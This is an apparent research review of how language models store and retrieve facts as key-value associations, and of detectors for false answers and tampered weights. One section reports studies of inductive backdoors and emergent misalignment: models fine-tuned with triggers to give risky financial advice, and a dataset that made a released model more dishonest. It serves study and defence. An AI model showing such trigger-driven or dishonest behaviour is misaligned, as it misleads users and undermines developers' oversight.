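Even when a model learns a simple fact, the key seems to include some incidental details of how the model learned it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". During training, they left the sentences unchanged but shifted the models' internal state towards the one that a different form of request, such as "Capital of X:", would produce. Afterwards, without any shift, the models were better at recalling the facts from a form of request that the researchers had not used to construct the shift. Accuracy reached 94%, compared with 72% when the researchers instead wrote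 5% of the facts as requests.

### Linking facts that have no connection

Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice codes in Java and that Raul lives in Paris. It may predict that Raul codes in Java. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this out-of-context reasoning, because the model connects facts from separate training examples. If Alice spoke French instead of coding in Java, the same step would be a sensible inference.

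The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared two facts, but the training data gave the second fact for only a fifth of the people. The researchers then asked the models for the second fact about the others and recorded where each model ranked the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. A model that put the five candidates of the right kind first, but in random order, would average 2.

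| Linked facts | Average rank, best model | Average rank, worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Seventeen of the 20 results for meaningless links were better than 2. The models learned such links from as few as four people per group, although less reliably than they learned the real link.

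Huang and colleagues explain this behaviour with a one-layer attention model. Its value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O together determine how strongly the model associates a subject with each answer. Theorists often replace the two matrices with their product, W_O W_Vᵀ, because it can represent the same solutions. But when gradient descent trains the product directly, it tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Training the matrices separately tends to minimise the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions.

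In a simplified example, the rows of a matrix stand for Paris and Java and the columns for Alice and Raul. The rows are (1, 1) and (1, x), where x is the unknown link between Raul and Java. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so minimizing it adds no link between Raul and Java. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. Minimizing it therefore makes the two columns the same, which gives Raul all of Alice's links, including the one to Java.

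In the full problem, training requires the right answer to lead every other by at least 1. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the lead on an unseen second fact is then at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people in a group with and without the second fact in training. With 4 and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5. When gradient descent trains the product directly, the right answer has no lead over the other possible second facts.

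This is a form of leakage, because Alice's value reaches Raul. The subjects' input vectors start at right angles, so they don't overlap until training gives people who share a city similar representations. The leakage also doesn't corrupt a stored fact about Raul's programming, because there was none. The theory explains where the overlap comes from, but its proof for separately trained matrices assumes simplified attention with fixed weights. It therefore shows a possible cause of the errors in the five language models, not an established one.

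### When the value is a whole character

Betley and colleagues found in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names can make it behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues include this result in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) among several cases in which narrow training data changed behaviour far outside its subject. In a related effect, called an inductive backdoor, the behaviour appears in response to cues that were absent from the training data.

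A stored pair explains this poorly. A question such as "What year is it?" contains no bird names, so nothing in it obviously matches the key. The value is easier to explain, since it could be a small signal that the rest of the network turns into a nineteenth-century manner, as with the triggers that switch a model to French. But if the model answers in this manner whatever the question, no particular cue triggers it, and fine-tuning has changed the model's default.

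The probability model's hidden keys fit better if each one stands for a kind of writer. Suppose the odds of a nineteenth-century writer start at 1 to 1,000, and each old bird name is ten times as likely to come from such a writer as from a modern one. Three independent names then make the odds even, and the language model would write about everything else in that character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats character as a hidden variable and examines why narrow training produces coherent changes instead of scattered errors. The weakness of this explanation is that someone can think of a character to fit almost any change after it has happened.

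*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) hypothesises that the representations of training and test prompts already overlap before fine-tuning, and that a new behaviour spreads further where the overlap is greater. Kaplan and colleagues' leakage formula has the same form, with subjects in place of prompts. The hypothesis is closer to key overlap than the character account is, and unlike that account, it predicts that the behaviour should weaken as questions become less like the training data.

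Results for deliberately trained triggers suggest that the trained behaviour can spread broadly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message. The model also misbehaved on general questions, and this depended only weakly on the trigger. This result is consistent with a change in the model's character, but it does not rule out overlap, since very different prompts may still have much in common inside the model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the overlaps first and use them to predict where the behaviour will appear.

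Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets that could be used to test an account based on keys. Each dataset produces one of eight unexpected behaviours, and many also affect models other than the small one used to find them. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted a resulting behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. An account based on keys would need to do at least as well to be useful for prediction.

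The researchers searched for these datasets, so the number does not show how often developers create one by accident. Ye and colleagues do cite one accidental case, a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after the model's release. The cause may also be spread over two stages of training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviours without any visible change, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

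A cue may also seem to be a new trigger when it had the same effect before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore subtracts the original model's response:

strength = (U_P − U_N) − (U⁰_P − U⁰_N)

U is how much the fine-tuned model shows the unwanted trait when given the suspected cue (P) or a neutral prompt (N), and U⁰ is the same measure for the original model. If a cue raises the trait from 5% to 30% in the fine-tuned model and from 5% to 25% in the original, its strength is 25 − 20 = 5 points. In one of the paper's tests, certain prompts made the fine-tuned models write more poetically, but they had almost as large an effect on the original model.

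Mahmoud and colleagues examined an inductive backdoor that gave a model a political bias rather than a broad character, and found only two features that consistently controlled it. Both responded specifically to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, unlike the general switches the researchers found in planted backdoors. A stored pair describes this bias much better than it describes the nineteenth-century persona, because both the cue and the content are narrow.

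## How often keys and values disagree in ordinary models

Ordinary models contain a great many pairs in which the key responds to one thing and the value promotes another, although the count depends heavily on how one defines disagreement. Such a pair might be a wrong binding, but an inspector could find bad data or tampering by looking for these pairs in the weights only if healthy models seldom contained them.

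Here, as in Geva and colleagues' work, the keys and values of feed-forward layers are weight vectors. Each unit, or neuron, has one key and one value. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likewise pairs a "key weight" with a "value weight".

### Comparing a value with the next word

In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a value's top word rarely matched the word that followed the text that activated its key most strongly. The researchers multiplied the value by the model's output matrix to score every word in the vocabulary, and took the highest-scoring word as the top word. The two words matched close to 0% of the time in layers 1 to 10. The rate rose quickly from layer 11, but only to the 3.5% already mentioned.

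A random guess from the vocabulary would agree 0.0004% of the time, so values in the upper layers clearly carry information about what comes next. But if agreement were used as a health check, more than 96% of the pairs would fail. In at least 68% of examples, a layer's own top word differed from the top word of every value in it, so the layers did not rely on a few well-matched pairs. The model was small and had learned only from Wikipedia, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

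Some of the disagreement comes from the test itself, because most texts can continue in several ways and the test uses only one continuation. Suppose a value assigned exactly the right probabilities to the words that follow its pattern, and the most likely word followed 20% of the time. The test would still count a disagreement in 80% of cases.

Geva and colleagues also compared each of the 100 values with the most confident top predictions against the 50 texts that activated its key most. For 46 of these values, at least one text continued with the predicted word. A value whose top prediction is "part" matched 92% of its texts, including one that ends with "in large". A value whose top prediction is "jail" matched only 4%, including a text about somebody "sentenced to twenty days in" jail. This key and value make sense together, but a test with a single text would usually count them as a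 mismatch.

Many keys also respond to more than one pattern. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and one key responded both to texts ending in "press" and to texts about the news. It is not obvious which pattern the value of such a key should match.

The test also reads every value as if it fed directly into the output. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive, since an early layer may produce values in a form that only later layers can use. The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 could therefore mean that this method can't read those values, rather than that they don't match their keys.

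### Neurons that write what they read

Comparing the weight vectors with one another avoids the output matrix. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for every feed-forward neuron in 12 models with gates. Leaving out constant terms, each neuron adds

Swish(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

to the residual stream. This is the gated formula from the opening section under other names, with w_gate for kᵢ, w_in for gᵢ and w_out for the value vᵢ. The neuron therefore reads two directions and writes a third. The researchers counted two directions as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 and as opposite if it was below −0.5, which gives six classes.

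| | w_gate similar or opposite to w_out | w_gate neither |
|---|---|---|
| w_in similar to w_out | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_in opposite to w_out | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_in neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of what it detects. In the conditional forms, the gate detects something else. For example, w_in and w_out might both represent the word "review" while w_gate represents the prediction of a verb. The neuron would then strengthen "review" mainly when the model predicts a verb. A proportional change neuron adds or subtracts what its gate detects, by an amount that depends on w_in.

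In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons wrote in a direction they also read, or in its opposite. The share reached 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were of the conditional enrichment type. The other 75% of all neurons had outputs orthogonal to both of the directions they read, so by this measure their values did not match their keys.

The median cosine between w_in and w_out changes with depth in much the same way in all 12 models, from positive in the early layers to negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related ideas, such as Dublin when the text mentions Ireland, and that the last layers remove what is not needed to predict the next word. They did not test this by switching neurons off. Whatever the reason, a value that opposes its key is not unusual in a late layer. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found depletion mostly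 in the earlier layers, so researchers would have to establish what is normal separately for each design.

A neuron's key and value can represent the same concept even when their cosine is low. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly at right angles although both detect the same concept. They call this double checking. The value can differ from the reading vectors in the same way. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1, 1), and a neuron has w_gate = (1, 0, 0), w_in = (0, 1, 0) and w_out = (0, 0, 1). The three vectors are at right angles to each other, so the neuron belongs to the orthogonal class. Yet each has a cosine of 0.58 with the concept, and the neuron responds to the concept by adding to it.

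A key and value that seem to contradict each other can still make sense together. One neuron in OLMo 7B promotes "these" when the model is leaning towards words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not yet towards "these". Its weights place it in the conditional depletion class, but it probably helps the model write "these days". The same neuron can also do different jobs in different contexts. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the two readings can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so there may be several keys to compare with one value.

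### Features that detect and features that act

The sparse autoencoders that researchers used to study familiar names and backdoors offer another way to look for disagreement. They rebuild a model's internal vector x in two steps:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector in W_enc, which determines how strongly the feature responds, and a decoder vector in W_dec, which the feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. These vectors act as key and value, but they belong to the autoencoder, not the language model.

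Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each decoder vector by the output matrix and listed its 20 top words. The input score is the share of the words on which the feature was most active that also appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplified the feature after the prompt "In my experience," and measured

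(1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the rank of the list's best-placed word among the model's predictions, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the word's probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity.

Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Only a few features scored high on both. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01, so amplifying them barely promoted the words on their own lists.

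These low scores do not necessarily mean that the features are badly matched. One early feature was active on "primary", and its list consisted of forms of that word. When the researchers amplified it strongly enough, the model repeated "school". This is a natural continuation of "primary", but it was not on the list, so the output score was almost zero. A feature that predicts words has the opposite problem. Geva and colleagues' pair that responds to a text ending in "a" and favours "while" would have an input score of zero, because it is active on "a" rather than "while". The two scores separate features that recognise a word from features that produce it, and a good hetero-associative pair will often do only one of these.

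The same kind of feature looks well matched when measured by direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors in Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in which Arad and colleagues rarely found the two roles together. The average was about 0.55 in the early layers, and the values for Llama 3.1 8B were well below Gemma's throughout.

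Even a perfect autoencoder need not have a cosine of 1 between its encoder and decoder vectors. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that decoder vectors represent what a feature contributes, while training adjusts encoder vectors to limit interference from other features. If two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an encoder vector that responds fully to the first and not at all to the second must be (1, −0.75), as in the least-squares memory. Its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.8, and this mismatch between key and value prevents interference from the second feature.

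Liu and Deng also show that the results depend heavily on how features are read. When they read decoder vectors through Llama's output matrix, almost no early features favoured a coherent group of words, but more than half of those in the last layer did. When they read encoder vectors through the input vectors instead, coherent features were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output words, both readings gave similar results, with coherent features most common near the first and last layers. Arad and colleagues' results for early layers may therefore not apply to a model like Llama.

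Some values don't match any word because the next layer's attention uses them. Liu and Deng identified features that should strongly affect where attention goes, then removed them one at a time. Depending on the layer, removing one typically changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control feature of similar size on the same text. A test based on vocabulary could easily misclassify such a feature as meaningless.

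A feature's effect may also vary too much to be described as a single value. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma 2 2B's output scores. Few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features for copying a word from earlier in the prompt had especially scattered effects, as expected when the word to copy differs each time. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects, but these still usually spanned several directions. A feature's decoder vector is the same in every context, and the variation arises in later layers.

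### The model's own pairs and learned features

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders give only a slightly cleaner list of pairs than the neurons do. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model's summaries of when a feature was active scored 0.78 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the neurons. The neurons did better on a test of whether one simple concept is needlessly split among several features.

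An annotator also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing where each came from, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every key, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count. If an inspector cannot tell what a key responds to, they cannot judge whether its value agrees with it.

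Different methods also produce different pairs. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' values with those of a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. For 41% of the neurons, no transcoder feature had a cosine of 0.3 or more, and only 5.7% had a close match, above 0.9. The transcoder may have split the model's pairs into simpler ones, or it may have produced some that the model doesn't contain. A mismatch in a learned feature could therefore come from the method rather than the model.

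### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose a detector flags every pair whose key and value disagree. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a fault after an alarm = odds before × (share of faulty pairs flagged / share of healthy pairs flagged)

Even if a detector that flags disagreement between keys and values catches every faulty pair, a flag can multiply the odds that a pair is faulty by at most 1 divided by the share of healthy pairs flagged. In the upper layers of the model Geva and colleagues studied, at most 3.5% of pairs agreed. If 96.5% of healthy pairs disagree, a flag raises the odds by less than 4%.

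The following counts are illustrative, not measured. They assume that 20 of a model's 65,536 key-value pairs are faulty and that a detector finds all 20. The total of 65,536 is taken from Geva and colleagues' model.

| Healthy pairs that disagree | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 63,223 | 20 | 0.03% |
| 75% | 49,137 | 20 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 655 | 20 | 3% |
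| 0.03% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The 75% in the second row is the share of orthogonal neurons in Llama 3.2 3B. For half of the alarms to be true, disagreement would have to be about 2,500 times rarer than 75%. Checking only the pairs active on a particular input helps little, because a typical input activates at least a tenth of them, which would still mean more than 6,000 false alarms at the highest rate of disagreement. Flagging only pairs unusual for their layer would reduce the number of false alarms, but Gerstner and Schütze found many outliers in almost every layer.

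The assumption that the detector finds every fault is also optimistic, because the key and value of a false fact can still match. If someone makes a model associate the Space Needle with Paris, the key still represents a landmark and the value a city, so a test of whether the two belong together would probably pass the pair. If keys and values disagreed less often in faulty pairs than in healthy ones, being flagged would be evidence that a pair is healthy.

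### Comparisons that remain informative

A more useful test compares a pair with a control that shares its ordinary quirks. Liu and Deng used this approach to check whether a feature affects the words its decoder vector favours. They removed a feature from a text that strongly activated it, then removed a control feature of similar size at the same position. Depending on the layer, the median change in the score of the feature's top word was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This test can confirm a value's effect, but not whether the value should have that effect.

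A trusted earlier version of the same model gives a better standard for comparison. Most pairs that look mismatched in the new version will have also looked mismatched in the old one, so the inspector can ignore them. If further training changed the top word of only 1% of healthy values, a detector that flagged changes would raise 655 false alarms in the illustration instead of 63,223. The 1% is invented, and finding the real figure would require clean fine-tunes of the same model. The method also cannot find a fault that was already in the earlier version, such as one from pretraining.

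The comparison should cover whole weight matrices as well as individual key-value pairs. A ROME edit, for instance, spreads one new fact over the values of many neurons, and each value may keep its old top word. The edit is still easy to recognize in the difference between the old and new weight matrices, which is a single outer product.

Neurons are convenient for this purpose because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart, unlike features from separately trained autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds differences even when the data is the same. In models where a few activations are extremely large, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on average 47 of an autoencoder's 50 most important features had no match in a second training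 run. Setting aside the one direction that contains most of the variation raised the share of matched features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without such a correction, an inspector who trained a new autoencoder for each version could mistake differences between the autoencoders for changes in the model. Using one autoencoder for both versions avoids this, but it may miss a direction that only the new version uses.

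## Detecting false answers by testing keys

Searching for stored keys and values that disagree would raise too many false alarms, because healthy models contain many pairs that look mismatched. Another approach is to test each answer by removing the cue it depends on most and checking which answer the model then ranks highest. Tong and colleagues built a detector on this idea. Their keys are hidden variables in a probability model and can't be observed directly, so the detector works on words in the prompt instead.

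### Removing the strongest cue

The main version of the detector needs the answer the model gave and a rival answer. It starts from the margin

m(x) = ℓ(given answer | x) − ℓ(rival answer | x)

where x is the prompt and ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token. A positive margin means only that the model prefers the answer it gave, since the detector doesn't know which answer is right.

The detector cuts the prompt into two-word pieces and neutralises one piece at a time, in the same way as in the keyword experiments. The effect of a piece s is

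u_s = m(x) − m(x with s neutralised)

A piece's effect is positive if the piece supports the given answer and negative if it supports the rival. The detector records the five largest effects in either direction, deletes the piece with the largest effect, and repeats the procedure on the shortened prompt. A simple classifier then uses 127 numbers to estimate whether the answer is right. Of these, 47 describe the likelihoods of the two answers and how they changed, and 80 summarise the model's internal activity.

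If the model selected the wrong key, the right association is intact but outweighed, so deleting the misleading cue should turn the chosen answer's margin over its rival negative. If the answer was right, deleting its best evidence should leave nothing that clearly favours the rival, so the margin should fall to about zero. In one example, the model wrongly chose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Deleting "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, in favour of Hawking. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka, and deleting a phrase about the Gairdner award reduced the margin from 1.63 to 0.01.

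Not every error follows this pattern. In the earlier experiment with competing keywords, the model still gave the wrong name in almost half of the new samples after the researchers neutralised the misleading keyword. The reasoning also holds only if the most influential piece supports the given answer. Deleting a piece that supports the rival answer strengthens the model's original choice.

### How well the detector works

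The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and DROP asks questions about a passage. The new domains are athletes, musicians and buildings, and the classifier tested on them was trained only on questions about scientists. The middle-layer probe and SAPLMA are classifiers that use the model's internal activity. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from the model, and semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. MiniCheck compares an answer with reference text.

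| Method | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.753 |
| SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 | 0.612 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 | – |
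| MiniCheck | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 | – |

The fall from 0.910 to 0.794 on ScientistQA fits the theory, because removing a misleading cue cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The theory also suggests that arithmetic is harder because a mistake may build up over several steps instead of coming from one phrase. On GSM8K, combining the detector with SelfCheckGPT raised the AUROC to 0.821.

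MiniCheck did better on ScientistQA because it had the scientists' full profiles. Checking an answer against a reliable reference text is therefore the better option when one is available. The two-stage detector is more useful when there is no such text.

The high score on new domains is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions for which the model knew about both candidates, and many of the people and buildings are famous. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored lower, at about 0.85. Scores fell further when the type of task changed. With Llama, a classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.709 on DROP, compared with 0.919 for one trained on DROP itself.

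Even an AUROC of 0.910 leaves many false alarms. At the standard cutoff, the detector's accuracy on ScientistQA questions with known facts was 82.5%, averaged over right and wrong answers. If it were equally accurate on both, and 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 83 wrong answers and 158 right ones, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be wrong.

### What contributes to the score

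On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, one of the two candidate answers is always right. The detector can compare them, while the methods in the table that read internal activity use only the answer the model gave. This comparison accounts for much of the detector's advantage. A classifier given the internal activity for both answers, without neutralising any words, scored 0.894 on questions with known facts. Adding the changes caused by neutralising words raised this to 0.910. The gains were larger for Qwen, from 0.762 to 0.853, and on new domains, where they ranged from 0.04 for Llama to 0.20 for Qwen.

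Removing the rival answer lowered the detector's score on the same questions from 0.902 to 0.866 with Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 with Qwen. The rival answer and the neutralised words therefore both help, but the information they provide partly overlaps.

The results give less support to the idea that a hidden right answer emerges in the second stage. According to the theory, the first stage alone should not separate right answers from wrong ones, because both can depend strongly on a single cue. Yet a classifier that used only the first stage reached 0.886, and adding the second stage raised this by only 0.024. Tong and colleagues suggest that neutralising a misleading keyword changes the model's preference more than neutralising a helpful one. This is hard to reconcile with their keyword experiment, where the average shift was slightly larger for right answers than for wrong ones.

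Choosing the most influential words also made only a modest difference on ScientistQA, where the AUROC was 0.889 with randomly chosen words and 0.908 in the matching test of the full method. The gap was larger on new domains, at 0.883 against 0.933. Selecting influential words therefore seems most useful when the questions differ from those used in training.

The detector needs a lot of computation. It processed about 74 altered prompts per question, which took 2.65 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Restricting the search to the parts of the prompt that received the most attention cut this to about 39 prompts and 1.68 seconds, with almost no loss in AUROC. The method also needs labelled answers to train the classifier, access to the model's likelihoods and internal activity, and, in its main version, a rival answer. For GSM8K and DROP, another language model had to generate the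 rival answer.

### Comparing the recalled answer with the text

Reading the model's internal state once would take much less computation. Researchers have often found a direction in that state that separates true statements from false ones, and an associative memory may explain where it comes from. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that the model compares the answer it has recalled with the one in the text.

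They built a transformer with a single attention layer and gave it pairs of statements, each made up of a subject x and an attribute y, such as "The capital city of France" and "Paris". The subject's input vector acts as the key, and the output direction of its learned attribute acts as the value. Training also makes the memory subtract whatever it reads. Leaving out constants, its matrix W gives

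We_x = u_g(x) − e_x and We_y = e_s(y) − u_y

where e and u are input vectors and output directions, g(x) is the attribute learned for the subject, and s(y) is the subject that has the attribute y. Attention adds the two results:

W(e_x + e_y) = (u_g(x) − u_y) + (e_s(y) − e_x)

If the stated attribute is "Paris", it matches the recalled one and everything cancels. If it is "Rome", four different vectors remain, and their sum has length 2 when all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

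This difference in length becomes a difference in direction when the model rescales its state to length one. Suppose every state also contains the same fixed vector, with length one and at right angles to the rest. After a true statement, only the fixed vector remains, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. After a false statement, the state has length √5, so rescaling shrinks the fixed part to about 0.45. A threshold on the length of the fixed part can now separate true statements from false ones, which was impossible before rescaling because that length was always one.

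This comparison is useful to a model if false statements tend to appear together, because recognising one helps it predict the next. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, since an article may mention an event only to deny that it happened. In training runs where 99% of examples were true, a slightly more realistic version of the toy model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly.

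Llama 3 8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts in some ways. The probability it gave to the correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving its internal state towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues still think real models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism.

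Even if they do, the signal shows whether a statement agrees with the model's memory, not whether it is true. Suppose a model has a wrong binding that links Barack Obama's birthplace to Chicago. It both recalls and writes Chicago, so the recalled and written answers cancel as they would for a correct answer. The signal could be more useful for detecting wrong-key selection. If a misleading word in the prompt produced the answer but the name still retrieves the right fact, the recalled and written answers would differ.

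The same reasoning may explain why some truth probes fail on negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified nearly every negated statement incorrectly. We would expect this if the early layers encode whether "Paris" matches "France" but do not yet reflect the effect of "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on negated statements too.

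Probes can also rely on clues in the text of an answer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R et al., 2026) addresses this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training probes to recognise whether that word is appropriate. Every answer appeared with both words, so its length and style gave no clue. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, probes trained only on TriviaQA reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covers more obscure subjects. Models therefore seem to contain some general information about whether their answers are correct, but these probes can't detect it reliably.

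### Errors that look like correct recall

Internal detectors have particular trouble when a false answer depends strongly on a real association, as with surnames and birthplaces in Wang and colleagues' work. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* uses the term "associated hallucinations" for false answers that depend strongly on the subject of the question, and "unassociated hallucinations" for the others.

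The questions were about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The researchers classified a false answer as associated if blocking attention from the person's name changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated false answers and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its false answers were associated.

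| Information used by the detector | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five new answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

This contrast comes partly from how the researchers classified errors. They selected associated errors because these depended on the name in much the same way as correct answers, so a detector based on attention was bound to have difficulty telling them apart. But overwriting the internal state at the name, without changing attention, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. In a late layer, the states for associated errors overlapped almost completely with those for correct answers, whereas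 the states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

The high scores for unassociated errors are also weak evidence that the detectors can tell true answers from false ones. Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87, and the best internal detector scored only 0.93. The detectors may mainly be detecting that the model has little information about an obscure person. That helps catch guesses, but not false associations with famous people.

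### Whether changing the prompt avoids the problem

Removing a cue does not solve this problem by itself. The method used to classify the errors already does something similar, and it affects associated errors at least as much as a typical correct answer. The direction of the effect might distinguish these errors from correct answers even though its size cannot, so it helps to have a rival answer and check whether the model shifts towards it.

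On ScientistQA questions with known facts, this approach clearly outperformed detectors that read internal activity for the given answer alone. But those questions contain several clues and name both candidates, so when the researchers delete a misleading clue, another can still lead to the right person. A prompt such as "The name of the father of [person]" has no comparable second clue. Deleting the name removes the only clue that could have retrieved the right father, and the model may never have learned who he was.

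Perturbation is therefore promising for detecting wrong-key selection in questions with several cues, but probably not for detecting a false association when it is the only one the model has. The two studies leave this untested, because Tong and colleagues did not sort their errors by dependence on the subject, and the other researchers did not test a perturbation detector. A direct test would use associated errors and separate facts the model can state under some other wording from facts it never states. If perturbation works only when the model can state the fact, it detects failed retrieval. If it works equally well for facts the model never states, the classifier must be using some other difference between right and wrong answers.

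The comparison should also avoid putting questions about the same person in both the training and test sets. When Tong and colleagues allowed this overlap, one internal probe's AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.904, while their own detector's hardly changed. A high score for an internal probe can therefore reflect training on the same people more than an ability to detect false answers.

### Predicting damage before fine-tuning

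Measuring key overlap can also reveal a risk of false answers before the model produces any. Kaplan and colleagues treated the model's representation of a subject as the key. The overlap they measured before fine-tuning correctly ranked four sets of new facts by how much each set would later damage old ones.

To use this, a developer could run the new subjects through the unchanged model together with known subjects whose facts matter. Between two similarly sized sets of new subjects, the one with the higher average squared overlap should do more damage. The calculation doesn't require rival answers or examples of errors.

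A developer can still use data with a high overlap. If the goal is only to teach a format or style, training just the attention layers avoids most of the harm. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, a model trained this way kept 93% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78% when they trained all the layers, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard training and 0.9 points when only the attention layers changed. Self-distillation, which allows the model to learn new facts, limited the fall to 1.7 points.

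The ranking comes from only four sets of equal size, all about the countries of invented places. It also leaves out the new answers, which can matter as much as the keys. The small associative memory in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* shows why. Its keys have the form

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction shared by all the keys and eᵢ is specific to one fact. Any two keys overlap by about α, so learning new facts pushes every old representation by roughly α times the average correction. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the corrections mostly cancel. If they are concentrated in one part of it, the corrections add up, and recall of old facts with answers elsewhere collapses. The key overlap is the same in both cases.

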